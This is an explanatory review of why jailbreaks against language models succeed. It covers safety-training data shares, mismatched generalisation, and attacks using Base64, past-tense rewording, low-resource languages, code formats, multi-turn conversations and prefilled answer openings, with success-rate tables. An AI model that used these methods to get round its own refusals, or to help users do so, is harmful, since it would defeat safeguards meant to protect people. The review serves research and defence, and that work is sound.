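# Jailbreaks by unfamiliar inputs, and the threat models behind AI refusals

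## How language models are trained to refuse, and what a jailbreak is

A large language model is a computer program that produces text one small piece at a time, each a likely continuation of the text before it. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. Developers train them on text that covers most of what people write about in public, including dangerous information such as how fraudsters work, how to break into a network, and how certain poisons act. Developers therefore also train the models to decline some requests. An input that gets around this training is called a jailbreak, and people have been using jailbreaks since ChatGPT came out. Why jailbreaks work is a separate question from how much harm they cause, although people often confuse the two.

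### From raw text to a model that declines

Training starts with pretraining. The developer collects a vast body of text and splits it into tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to raise the probability of the token that did come next. The procedure minimises −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁), summed over every position t in the text. This formula does not distinguish harmful text, such as a scam email, from harmless text, such as a cake recipe. The result is a base model, which is good at continuing text but poor at answering questions, and may well follow a question with more questions.

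Instruction tuning turns the base model into an assistant. The developer gathers requests, pairs each with a good response, and trains the model on the pairs. The formula barely changes: −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁), where x is the request, y is the response, and the sum now runs over the response alone. *Instella* (2025) describes training a small open model with three passes over 2.3 million such pairs.

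Safety training, the later stage in which a model learns to decline harmful requests and behave acceptably, uses the same methods on different examples. Some of the requests are harmful, and the example responses politely decline them. Developers often add preference training, which takes two responses to the same request and makes the better one more probable relative to the worse. Many also use reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own responses, a grader scores them, and training reinforces the ones that score well. Safety training isn't always a separate stage. Instella's developers aimed for safe answers in a final round of preference training, while other developers mix safety examples into instruction tuning from the start.

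A refusal is therefore a learned tendency, not the result of checking a list of forbidden topics. Safety training makes a model likely to refuse certain kinds of request. Whether the model is also likely to refuse a request that looks very different depends on how far that training generalizes.

Some researchers want to build safety into pretraining. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) and *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) both alter the pretraining of experimental models with that aim. Both still include safety training after pretraining. The first fine-tunes on public collections of safety examples, and in the second, such examples make up 10% of the post-training mixture by default.

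### How small the safety share is

Most commercial developers disclose little about their training data. The best source on how much data each stage of training uses is Olmo 3, a family of models for which the Allen Institute for AI published the data from every stage. Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025), in *Olmo 3*, describe pretraining on up to 5.9 trillion tokens, followed by 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering, and then 50 or 100 billion more to accustom the model to long documents. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) puts all later training, including instruction tuning and safety training, at about 45 billion tokens, less than 1% of the pretraining total. For SmolLM3, another open model, the same paper gives 37.5 billion tokens against 8 trillion for pretraining, which is also less than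 1%.

Safety examples are a small part of that small part:

| Olmo 3 training step | All prompts | Safety prompts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning, 7B "Think" model | 2,268,468 | 89,642 | 4% |
| Fine-tuning, "Instruct" models | 2,152,112 | 110,295 | 5% |
| Preference training, "Instruct" models | 259,922 | 26,671 | 10% |

Safety examples make up 4% of the prompts used in training after pretraining. If they also made up 4% of the tokens in that later training, there would be roughly three safety tokens for every ten thousand pretraining tokens. The true ratio is probably lower, because the mathematics and coding examples include long worked solutions.

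The safety data is also much less varied than pretraining text, which comes in nearly every language, format and register that people use online. Every safety prompt in the table comes from one of three existing public collections. In *Enhancing Model Defense Against Jailbreaks with Proactive Safety Reasoning*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) built their defence on 4,994 short harmful requests covering 48 topics.

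Safety data is harder to collect than pretraining text, which already exists and doesn't need anyone to supply a right answer. A safety example needs a harmful request that somebody thought of in advance and a response that a person or another model wrote with care. Too many refusals also make the assistant less useful. Yang and colleagues warn that training on refusals alone could lead a model to reject everything, so they mix in ordinary questions. Safety data can also reduce a model's abilities. When the Olmo team tried adding different kinds of data to a base mixture for their previous model, safety data gave the lowest average score of the eight additions they tested (27.0, against 29.0 for the base mixture alone), and the coding score fell from 23.2 to 14.0. That is one experiment on one older model, but it gives developers a reason to keep the safety portion modest.

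Instruction tuning, like safety training, uses far less data than pretraining, yet models learn to follow instructions in forms that must be rare in the tuning data. A small amount of safety data therefore doesn't show that safety training must fail on strange inputs. The question is why following instructions generalizes further than refusing some of them.

### Refusals by the model and blocks by a classifier

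A request can also fail without the model declining it. Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* describes how developers across the industry are combining refusal training with filters that check a model's inputs and outputs after release. One such filter is a safety classifier, a separate model that blocks or reroutes any input or output it flags.

Anthropic's Claude Fable models, for example, have classifiers that check every request, according to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, a help page that covers the current Fable 5.2. The classifiers flag offensive hacking techniques, much of the biology that has both medical and harmful uses, and a few other subjects. In the Claude apps, a flagged biology question normally goes to a less capable model, Opus 5, and the user sees a notice of the switch. No model answers attempts to extract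 Fable's private reasoning. The classifiers also check files and web results that the model takes in, so text the user never typed can trigger a block.

A block by a classifier and a refusal by the model can look the same from outside. In *Classifier fallback and billing for Claude Fable 5*, Bricken, Murag and Grace (2026) tell programmers that the two are distinct, but that their software receives both labelled "refusal". Another field can identify the classifier responsible, but it is sometimes empty.

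"Refusal" in the broad sense covers both a model declining a request and a separate classifier blocking it. The difference hardly matters to most users, but it matters a good deal for explaining jailbreaks. A classifier has its own training data and therefore its own gaps, and it may still block an attacker who has found a gap in the model's safety training. Because a test of a finished product measures the two together, only a test of the model without the classifier gives direct evidence of how far its safety training reaches.

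### What counts as a jailbreak

Suppose a restaurant runs a chatbot that has learned the kitchen's recipes, and the owner has trained it to keep the house sauce recipe secret. In every training example, a customer asked for the recipe outright in English. Those examples are the training distribution for this behaviour, meaning the range and mix of inputs covered in training. A request in Welsh is an out-of-distribution input because it is unlike those examples. If the Welsh request gets the recipe, it is a jailbreak, an input built to make a model answer a request it had learned to refuse. If the same trick worked for every secret recipe in the kitchen, security researchers would call it a universal jailbreak, a single method that works for most of the forbidden requests in a domain.

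Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, define a jailbreak more exactly. For a prompt P that asks for something the model should refuse, a jailbreak attack submits a modified prompt P′ to try to get an on-topic response to P. They sort the outcomes into refusals, on-topic responses and unclear cases, such as when a model misunderstands P′ and talks about something else. They remark that many of the on-topic responses looked accurate, but they did not grade correctness, so a wrong answer can still count as a successful jailbreak.

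The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests, or of attempts, that get a harmful answer. These two rates can differ widely. Suppose a rival tries to extract 40 secret recipes, with ten attempts at each, and 48 of the 400 attempts succeed, yielding 30 different recipes. The attack success rate is 12% by attempt and 75% by recipe. The rate also depends on which requests are tested. Golchin and Wetter (2026) found that widely used test sets rely too heavily on overtly alarming words, which real attackers have reason to avoid. A low rate on such a set may show little more than that the model refuses requests that contain alarming words.

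Researchers use a separate term, uplift, for how much more likely or able a person is to succeed with AI help than with the best alternative, usually the internet. If 30 of 100 home cooks can reproduce the sauce with cookbooks and a search engine, and 36 of another 100 can do it when they also have the chatbot, the uplift is six percentage points. The uplift may be small even when the recipe is complete and correct, because much of cooking is tacit knowledge, such as how a sauce feels when it is about to split, which people learn by doing and find hard to put into words.

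A threat model is an account of who might cause harm, what steps they would take, what stops them now, and what AI would change. The restaurant's threat model might involve a rival cook who wants to sell the same sauce. The rival must get the recipe, buy the ingredients, cook the sauce to the same standard and find customers. The secrecy of the recipe and the difficulty of the cooking now stand in the way, and a chatbot that leaked the recipe would remove the first obstacle. In computer security, the term is also used more narrowly to describe an attack on the software itself. The US standards agency NIST (2025) similarly classifies attacks on AI systems by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

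Refusals also have drawbacks. Over-refusal is the refusal of a request that is legitimate and safe to answer, such as when a chatbot will not tell a customer with an allergy whether the sauce contains nuts. Deciding what to refuse is hardest for dual-use knowledge, which has both legitimate and harmful uses. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom.

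### Two claims

The first claim is that jailbreaks work because safety training does not extend to unfamiliar inputs. Wei and colleagues proposed a version of it in 2023 as one of two explanations for jailbreaks. They called it mismatched generalisation, meaning that a model's abilities extend to kinds of input that its safety training does not reach. Others have since stated the claim more broadly. A forum post, *Jailbreaking is Empirical Evidence for Inner Misalignment and Against Alignment by Default*, describes a jailbreak as a prompt that is out of distribution "in a broad sense" relative to safety training, and Golchin and Wetter treat being out of distribution as one of three defining properties of a real-world attack.

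The claim that every jailbreak works because its input is unfamiliar explains nothing if the only evidence of unfamiliarity is that the model failed to refuse, because every jailbreak is then unfamiliar by definition. To test the claim, researchers need a way to establish that an input is unlike the safety training data before they find out whether the attack works. They also need to check whether familiar inputs ever succeed.

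The second claim is that refusals rest on threat models that overlook skills and materials. On this view, developers treat information as the main obstacle to a malicious person causing a catastrophe, when the harder parts are getting supplies, working in a laboratory and making the result function. Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, argues that assessments of AI and biological weapons give too much weight to written instructions and too little to tacit knowledge and the later stages of a weapons programme. Abi Olvera, in *Tacit Knowledge*, stresses the muscle memory and sense memory that delicate laboratory work requires. *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (2024) calls for analysis of the whole chain, including materials, specialised skills and laboratory facilities, instead of tests of a model's knowledge alone.

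All three are criticisms of how people assess the risk. None is a study of refusals, so drawing conclusions about refusals from them requires a separate argument. A developer could accept the criticism about tacit knowledge in full and still block dangerous requests because, in its view, its model now does more than provide information. Anthropic reasons in roughly this way about Fable 5. It says the model can outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks and give operational support on others, and that it could offer a malicious user capabilities available nowhere else.

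The seriousness of a jailbreak depends on how much harm it enables, as well as how easily people can evade refusals. Someone who considers only the ease of evasion will see every jailbreak as a disaster. Most people could do little with the information a jailbreak gives them, but that doesn't by itself excuse weak refusals, because an attacker who already has the skills and materials may be missing exactly that information.

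## Why safety training misses unfamiliar inputs

According to Wei and colleagues, a jailbreak by mismatched generalisation needs an input that lies outside the range of the safety training data but within the range of the pretraining text. The Welsh-speaking customer gets the sauce recipe only because the restaurant's chatbot understands Welsh. A chatbot that had never been trained on Welsh would be no better prepared to refuse, but it wouldn't understand the request. Many strange inputs fail as jailbreaks because the model can't make sense of them.

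### The 2023 experiment

Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, all new in the spring of 2023. They used two sets of harmful requests. The first had 32 requests, 16 from OpenAI's own report on GPT-4 and 16 adapted from Anthropic's records of deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave. GPT-4 wrote the second set, and the team kept 317 requests that neither GPT-4 nor Claude would answer when the request was made plainly. Nobody on the team looked at the second set until they had finished collecting data, so they could not have tailored their attacks to it.

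They tested 30 methods on the first set, including a control that sent each request unchanged. Others used encodings, role play, odd demands about the form of the answer, or combinations of these. They labelled every response by hand.

| Method (32 requests) | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Request in Base64, answer in plain text | 9% | 0% |
| Request and answer both in Base64 | 34% | 38% |
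| Most successful combination for that model | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 attacks | 100% | 100% |

At least one of the three best attacks worked on 96% of the 317 unseen requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

Base64 is a standard way of writing computer data as plain letters and digits. Large models learn it in pretraining, and safety training is unlikely to include harmful requests written in it. This makes it a simple example of mismatched generalisation, but the attack hardly worked when only the request was in Base64. Most of the effect appeared when the answer was in Base64 too, which suggests that the words a model has already written affect whether it goes on to refuse. The 94% also reflects more than mismatched generalisation, because the combinations draw on competing objectives, the paper's other explanation, in which training to be helpful conflicts with training to refuse.

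Results from GPT-3.5 Turbo are better evidence. The Base64 attack worked on a third of requests to GPT-4 but only 3% of requests to this weaker model, which gave unclear replies to 91% of them, mostly because it could not read the message. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models and more data would not fix the problem by themselves, since each new ability adds a kind of input that safety training must cover. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect. A filter built on a weaker model, for instance, would miss harmful requests written in a form it could not read.

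They also doubted that developers could patch attacks one at a time. Claude v1.3 had apparently been trained against harmful role play. It refused every role-play attack, and even a harmless request framed as role play, but other attacks still worked.

This argument is about scaling alone, and developers can also extend safety training to a format once they know about it, as they quickly did with Base64. Later in 2023, *Low-Resource Languages Jailbreak GPT-4* (Yong, Menghini and Bach) reported that the Base64 attack worked on only 0.19% of 520 requests to a newer version of GPT-4. People still use ciphers as attacks, but forced reasoning seems to make them less effective. *Arbitrary Cipher Attacks Against Large Language Models Do Not Require Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes one such attack and predicts that it will mostly fail against Claude 5 models and later, because users can no longer switch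 off the reasoning these models do before answering. This fits the idea of parity rather well, because the safeguard is the model's own ability to work out what a message means.

### Average refusal rates and an attacker's choice

An invented example shows why one gap matters so much. Suppose there are 100 equally common ways of putting a harmful request, and safety training covers 99 of them. The model refuses 99.9% of the time when the request comes in a covered form, and 20% of the time when it comes in the last form. The average refusal rate is

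0.99 × 99.9% + 0.01 × 20% ≈ 99.1%.

A developer who tested the model on a fair sample of requests would be pleased with that result. But an attacker who has found the gap has no reason to use the other 99 forms. Each try succeeds 80% of the time, so if tries are independent, the chance of at least one success in three is 1 − 0.2³, or 99.2%.

The attacker doesn't need to know which form is uncovered. Trying each of the 100 forms once succeeds about 82% of the time, almost entirely because of the uncovered form. If the developer closes the gap, so that the model refuses 99.9% of the time on every form, the average refusal rate rises only from 99.1% to 99.9%, but the attacker's chance of success on the previously uncovered form drops from 80% to 0.1%. The average refusal rate is a reasonable guide to how the model handles requests phrased in the usual ways, but it is close to useless when an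 attacker chooses the input.

Real gaps are less tidy. Repeated tries are rarely independent, since some requests resist every wording. Nor do gaps always sit in exotic places.

### Ordinary rewordings

In *Does Safety Training of LLMs Generalize to Semantically Related Natural Prompts?*, Addepalli, Yerram and colleagues (2024) looked for gaps in safety training using ordinary prompts related to known harmful requests. They took 100 harmful requests from a public test set and had a language model write about 1,000 plain paraphrases of each. A second set contained about 1,000 natural questions per request, on the same subject but with more specific detail. Neither set used tricks, and the team did not adjust the questions in response to refusals.

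For GPT-4, at least one paraphrase worked on 41% of the requests, and at least one of the more detailed questions worked on 82%. For GPT-3.5, the rates were 66% and 93%. A question counted as working only if it got a harmful answer at least three times out of four.

On GPT-4o, an average of only 36 of the 1,000 detailed questions per request got a harmful answer, but 89 of the 100 requests had at least one question that succeeded. This resembles the invented example, except that there are many small gaps instead of one large one. With 1,000 tries per request, though, an occasional mistake by the automated grader can make a request count as broken when the model never gave a harmful answer. Requiring at least ten successful questions per request lowers the share of requests counted as broken on GPT-4o from 89% to 68%, and requiring a hundred lowers it to 8%.

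Newer models still have this problem. *ADVERSA* (2026) reports a test of Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.2, with five conversations per model. Attacks succeeded in two conversations with Claude and one with each of the others. Three of those four attacks succeeded on the first message, and two of those three messages presented the request as graduate-level research. Five conversations per model are far too few to rank the models, but they do show that a successful attack can still look ordinary.

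### The past tense

Changing the tense alters a request slightly more. In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024) rewrote 100 harmful requests as questions about how people did these things in the past. They allowed up to 20 rewrites per request and counted a success if GPT-4 judged any of the answers harmful. They then repeated the test in the future tense.

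| Model | Direct request | Future tense | Past tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 11% | 27% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 5% | 53% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 0% | 25% | 74% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 61% | 88% |
| o1-preview | 2% | 56% | 78% |

A different judge put the past-tense success rate on GPT-4o at 65% rather than 88%, so the exact numbers are uncertain, but the increase was clearly large. A single past-tense rewriting worked on GPT-4o 57% of the time. If each try had been independent, 20 tries would have worked on practically every request. The actual figure was 88% because GPT-4o refused a minority of requests on all 20 tries.

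Andriushchenko and Flammarion believe past-tense attacks work mainly because they are out of distribution relative to the refusal examples in training. To test this, they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 394 past-tense versions of 50 of the requests, each paired with a refusal, and tested it on the other 50. When refusals made up 5% of the fine-tuning examples and ordinary conversations made up the rest, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%. Over-refusal, measured on borderline but harmless requests, rose from 3% to 22%. When refusals made up 2% of the examples, the attack still worked on 24% of requests, but over-refusal was only 6%.

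So adding the missing examples to the training data closes the gap. But over-refusal also rose, and a model that refuses more in general will refuse more past-tense requests whether or not unfamiliarity was the problem. Another possible explanation is that a model answers past-tense requests because it classes them as harmless questions about history. The o1 models, which reason before they answer, give this explanation some support. In the successful attacks, summaries of their reasoning mentioned that the request might be harmful, so the unfamiliar form had hardly kept the models from detecting the danger, and they often went on to answer because the request was a historical reference. Their answers were less specific, though, and some would have been of little use to an attacker.

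Separate filters had the same weakness. OpenAI's input filters for o1 blocked an average of 78% of the direct requests but only 27% of the past-tense ones.

The weakness has since turned up in image generators. Mukhopadhyay (2026), in *PAST2HARM*, rewrote requests for forbidden images in the past tense and added more historical framing after each refusal. The method succeeded on 67% of requests to OpenAI's GPT-Image-2, 83% to Google's Nano Banana Pro and 100% to SD-XL, an older open model. As with text, the future tense worked less well. These rates come from repeated, adaptive attempts, so they are not comparable with rates from a single rewording.

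### Other languages

Translation changes almost everything about a request except its meaning. Yong and colleagues used Google Translate to put 520 harmful requests into 12 languages, gave them to a mid-2023 version of GPT-4, and translated the answers back. The English originals succeeded less than 1% of the time, compared with 53% for Zulu, 43% for Scots Gaelic, 29% for Hmong and 16% for Guarani. An attacker who could try all four of these languages, which have little text online, would have succeeded on 79% of the requests. For four widely written languages, including Mandarin and Arabic, the figure was 11%.

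Hmong and Guarani worked less well than Zulu as jailbreaks because GPT-4 often could not handle them. About two-thirds of its replies in those languages were unclear, compared with 30% in Zulu. As the two-part definition of mismatched generalisation predicts, the most dangerous language was one that GPT-4 could handle fairly well but that its safety training had apparently neglected.

Translation alone has since become much less effective against the major commercial models. *Multilingual jailbreaking of LLMs using low-resource languages* (Marx and Dunaiski, 2026) tested seven models from 2024 and 2025 with 47 harmful requests in Afrikaans, Kiswahili, isiXhosa and isiZulu. Only DeepSeek gave harmful answers more than 10% of the time, with a high of 17% in isiZulu. Another team had measured a rate of 83% in Kiswahili on a 2023 version of GPT-3.5.

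The gap has not closed everywhere. *LSR* (2026) found that Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 90% of harmful requests in English but 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala. With only 14 requests per language, each reply changes the rate by seven points, but one or two odd replies could not explain the difference between English and Igala. The four lower rates also roughly follow how much text each language has online. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (2026), a review of the field, also finds across many studies that models are less safe in languages with fewer resources.

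Refusals learned mainly in English may carry over to other languages because the languages seem to share one mechanism for refusing. A model turns each input into long lists of numbers, and researchers can find a direction in that space along which inputs the model refuses differ from inputs it answers. In *Refusal Direction Is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages*, Wang et al. (2025) found that a direction extracted from English prompts could disable refusals in other languages almost perfectly. If the mechanism is shared, a harmful request in Igala probably succeeds because it doesn't trigger the mechanism, not because the model lacks one for Igala. Andriushchenko and Flammarion suggest that refusals carry over less well to the past tense because a model represents the same idea similarly in different languages but must represent past and present differently. Their hypothesis fits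 widely written languages better than it fits Zulu in 2023.

### Requests in the form of code

The most systematic test of distance from safety training data uses computer code, which is common in pretraining and, at least in 2024, was rare in safety training. In *CodeAttack*, Ren, Gao and colleagues (2024) presented 520 harmful requests to eight models as programming tasks, using three formats, each less like ordinary prose than the one before. The average attack success rate rose from 51% to 68% to 78% across the formats. For the mid-2023 GPT-4, the rates were 22%, 28% and 80%. Switching from Python to Go, a less popular programming language, raised the rate on Claude 2 from 24% to 74%.

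The trend reversed for some weaker models. Llama-2 7B went from 33% to 88%, then back down to 54% in the strangest format. Here again, the model was safer because it misunderstood the request, tending to mistake the first word for the whole task.

These results are stronger evidence than a list of successful attacks, because the order of the formats comes from how the researchers built them, not from how well the attacks worked. Still, the order rests on intuition about what resembles prose, and the formats differ in other ways. The researchers suspect that training on code gives a model a strong tendency to finish any program it sees, which would help the attack however familiar the format was. They also question whether encoded text such as Base64 is as far out of distribution as it looks to a person, since a model that decodes it easily may represent it much like the original sentence.

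Models that reason before answering resisted this code attack far better. In the same lead author's next study, which tested newer models, the attack worked on 70.5% of requests to GPT-4o and 39.5% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but on only 2% of requests to o1, a reasoning model.

### Long conversations and combined attacks

In *LLMs know their vulnerabilities*, Ren, Li and colleagues (2024) had one language model hold conversations with another. Each conversation started from a person, book or event connected with a harmful subject and moved towards that subject over at most five messages, each of which looked innocent by itself. They tested six models and allowed three conversations per request. The average success rate was 77.7%, with 84.5% for GPT-4o and 60% for o1. No other method in the comparison got above 14% on o1, and translation, which had worked very well in 2023, scored zero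 on every model except GPT-3.5.

The researchers call this a "natural distribution shift" because the prompts resemble pretraining text, but safety training has not covered them. When the researchers fine-tuned models on conversations of this kind, the models resisted the attack much better but lost some usefulness.

Later results depend heavily on who writes the conversations. *Automating Deception* (2025) generated them automatically and rarely succeeded against Gemini 2.5 Flash (0.2% for illegal requests, zero for offensive ones), while OpenAI's models were the most vulnerable. Marx and Dunaiski started from conversations that people had already used to jailbreak a model in English. Replayed in English, these worked in 53% to 84% of 55 cases, depending on the model. The average was 73% in English, 69% in Afrikaans, 62% in Kiswahili, and under 50% in isiZulu and isiXhosa.

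Attacks succeeded most often in English, the most familiar language. Marx and Dunaiski attribute the lower rates in the other languages to poor machine translation, and success rose by about 12 points in isiZulu and isiXhosa when native speakers carried out the attacks. But it also rose by 15 points in English, where no translation was needed. The native speakers could also adapt to each reply, which may account for much of the gain. Either way, switching to a less familiar language did not make the attacks more effective than they already were in English.

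Combining familiar techniques can also produce an unfamiliar input. Shida, Imai and Kansa (2026), in *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment*, tested this on gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, with ten requests in each of seven categories of harm. One technique used alone succeeded in one category (14.3%), while three together succeeded in five (71.4%). One pair also succeeded in five, so adding a third technique to it did not raise the success rate.

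The arithmetic behind the worry is sound, since ten techniques can form 1,023 combinations and no developer will write training examples for all of them. But the experiment by Shida and colleagues is weak support, because it covers one small model and each reported percentage comes from a count out of seven. Their results also fit both of the explanations they give, that the combinations lie beyond what safety training covers and that they overload the model's reasoning.

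Newer models block many known attacks but are still vulnerable to new ones. *For Research Purpose Only* (2026) found that its own attack on GPT-5.6 Sol worked for 36% to 38% of requests in one test set, while every other method it tried was ineffective or blocked before reaching the model.

### What "out of distribution" means when the data are secret

Outside researchers don't have access to the safety data behind GPT-4, Claude or Gemini, so they mostly infer whether an input is unfamiliar by considering what such data probably contain. Mukhopadhyay, for instance, points out that safety datasets consist overwhelmingly of present-tense requests. This approach avoids circular reasoning, but it is still a guess about any particular commercial model.

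The phrase "out of distribution" also leaves open which distribution is meant. Addepalli and colleagues describe four nested regions, from smallest to largest: the safety training data, pretraining text, all meaningful text, and every possible string of characters. They call their rewordings "in-distribution" because these lie within the region of pretraining text, and they blame the failures on a shift away from the safety data. These claims are consistent because they refer to different regions. But two papers can easily seem to disagree about whether an attack is out of distribution when they agree on all the facts.

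It is harder to say how far an input must be from the training data to count as out of distribution. If a plain paraphrase counts, then so does almost everything a user types, including the many harmful requests that models refuse, and the term explains nothing. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by reserving "mismatched generalisation" for regions that safety training leaves out altogether, and using "lack of robustness" for regions it covers with too few examples. By this division, Zulu in 2023 is a case of mismatched generalisation, and most of the rewordings that Addepalli and colleagues collected show a lack of robustness. A developer can fill a missing region by collecting examples of that kind, but can't tell what to collect from 36 bad wordings scattered among 1,000.

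*On distance-dependent jailbreak refusal training* (Wang, 2026) sets out a design for measuring distance directly, using three small open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. Distance here is measured between the model's own numerical representations of two prompts. From a public collection of more than 80,000 examples, Wang selected 47 jailbreak prompts with many close neighbours for training the models to refuse, and 2,999 others at varied distances for testing. Because he chose the added training examples himself, he does not have to guess what they were. If refusals become steadily less common with distance from the 47, unfamiliarity is a real cause and can be used to make predictions, but not if distant prompts gain as much protection as nearby ones. The design does not account for whatever safety training the three models had already received.

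Addepalli and colleagues made a similar but rougher measurement. On GPT-3.5, success fell as they restricted their questions to ones closer in meaning to the original request. But a stricter limit also leaves fewer questions to try, so some of that fall would have happened anyway.

Measurements inside models give mixed evidence on whether jailbreaks are unfamiliar inputs. *Revisiting JBShield* (2026) examined attack strings found by automated search, which usually look like nonsense. It measured how far each input lay from the bulk of normal inputs, relative to the spread of those normal inputs. The median was 7.1 for the attack strings and 2.7 for both harmless and plainly harmful prompts. By this measure, which doesn't depend on whether an attack succeeds, the strings are out of distribution. But *TERM* (2026) mapped several families of jailbreak inside Llama 3.1 8B and found them scattered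 over different regions, often overlapping with harmless inputs. *TERM* treats the maps as illustrations, not proof, because reducing so many dimensions to a picture can distort distances. Even so, it seems unlikely that all jailbreaks occupy one unfamiliar region that a developer could block.

The other useful test is to change the training data. If models learn to refuse only what resembles their examples, training on one kind of attack should protect against that kind but do little against kinds that look different. Researchers often skip testing the different kinds. *Incomplete Prompt Jailbreaks in Large Language Models* (2026) tested them for prompts that break off unfinished, which a model tends to continue. Training on some kinds of unfinished prompt did not protect the model against most of the others, and it made the model more vulnerable to several. Its authors conclude that the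 model had learned surface patterns rather than the idea of a harmful continuation.

Mismatched generalisation therefore helps explain a jailbreak when researchers can establish beforehand that the input is far from the safety data, and when the model demonstrably understands it. The code formats and languages used in the 2023 jailbreaks nearly meet both conditions. For past-tense requests, mismatched generalisation is one of two plausible explanations. For conversations in everyday English, it mostly redescribes the jailbreak, because saying that the training had no examples of a harmful aim spread over several innocent messages adds little to saying that the aim was well hidden.

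There is also evidence that dissimilar-looking attacks have something in common. In *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery used one class of jailbreaks to derive a correction to a model's internal state, and the correction also made other, very different classes less effective. If many attacks suppress the same internal mechanism, an unfamiliar input may be just one of several ways to do so.

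## Other explanations of why jailbreaks work

Unfamiliarity is one of several explanations of why jailbreaks work, and most of the others could be true alongside it. To tell them apart, researchers need attacks for which the explanations predict different results.

### Competing objectives

A chatbot learns to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and these aims can conflict. Wei and colleagues call this competing objectives. An attacker exploits this by writing a prompt in which refusing would mean disobeying a harmless-looking instruction or producing improbable text. Nothing in the prompt has to be unfamiliar. Shida and colleagues count the common trick of presenting a request as research or education as an example, so the attacks in *ADVERSA* that posed as graduate research are probably examples too.

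The best evidence comes from Wei and colleagues' controls. One of their attacks gave the model rules for its answer that excluded the usual wording of a refusal. It worked on 25% of the 32 requests to GPT-4 and 16% of those to Claude v1.3. When they reversed the rules, so that the prompt looked much the same but encouraged apologies, it worked on none. Another attack told the model to begin with an enthusiastic phrase, and worked on 22% of requests to GPT-4. With a plain greeting instead, it worked on 6%. If these prompts had succeeded because they looked odd, the control versions should have worked about as often. The numbers are small (25% is eight requests), but a drop from eight to zero is unlikely to be chance.

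Another test is whether a jailbreak works on weaker models. Base64 nearly always failed on GPT-3.5 Turbo, which couldn't decode it, but attacks that exploit competing objectives need only a model that follows instructions. Two such attacks worked more often on GPT-3.5 Turbo than on GPT-4: a popular role-play prompt (97% of requests versus 75%) and an instruction to use short words (69% versus 22%).

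Wei and colleagues trace the conflict to the formula used in training. OpenAI based GPT-4's training on that of an earlier model, InstructGPT, whose reinforcement learning maximised roughly

reward − β × (drift from the starting model) + γ × (log-probability of pretraining text).

Only the reward term can favour a refusal. The other two terms keep the model close to its earlier behaviour, so training trades some safety for fluency whenever β and γ are positive. A bigger model trained on more data would have the same trade-off. If the cause is instead unfamiliar inputs, enough of the right examples would fix the problem.

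The competing objectives explanation is too easy to apply after the fact. Whenever a model answers a harmful request, someone can say helpfulness outweighed safety. The controls show that the wording of the instruction matters, but not that two objectives conflict inside the model, and Wei and colleagues say they have only indirect confirmation. The rules may have worked simply because they kept the model from writing the first words of a refusal.

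### Shallow alignment

In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call a model's alignment (its training to behave as its developers intend) shallow if it mainly changes the first few tokens of the model's answers.

Refusals tend to start the same way. Llama-2-7B-Chat began its responses to 96.1% of a set of 330 harmful requests with one of two stock phrases. The base version of the model, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with the first words of a refusal, that rate fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the words. The base model had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal, once begun, usually continues. Safety training could therefore achieve most of its effect by changing only the opening of a response.

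To find out whether it had, they compared the safety-trained model with the base model at each position in a set of harmful answers. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

where p(w) and q(w) are the probabilities that the trained model and the base model give to a possible next token w. It is zero when the two models make identical predictions. The divergence was high over the first few tokens and much lower afterwards.

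Suppose a model has a 0.1% chance of starting a harmful answer, and a 90% chance of finishing one that it has started. The chance of a complete harmful answer is 0.001 × 0.9, or 0.09%, so the model looks very safe. But if an attacker can write the start of the answer, that chance rises to 90%.

Some developers' interfaces let users write the start of the model's answer, and anyone running an open model can do the same. When Qi and colleagues supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, Llama-2-7B-Chat produced harmful content 42.1% of the time. With 40 tokens, the rate was 57.0%.

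The weakness persists. Struppek, Ceballo and Pelrine (2026), in *A few lines of text bypass Kimi K3.1 Pro's safeguards*, report tests by the research organisation FAR.AI on requests for help with chemical, biological and cyber attacks. Kimi K3.1 Pro complied with 0.3% of direct requests, where it wrote its own opening. When the testers supplied the opening, using the same short text every time, the highest compliance rate they found was 99.4%. *ShallowDefend* (2026) also treats shallowness as a known property of current models.

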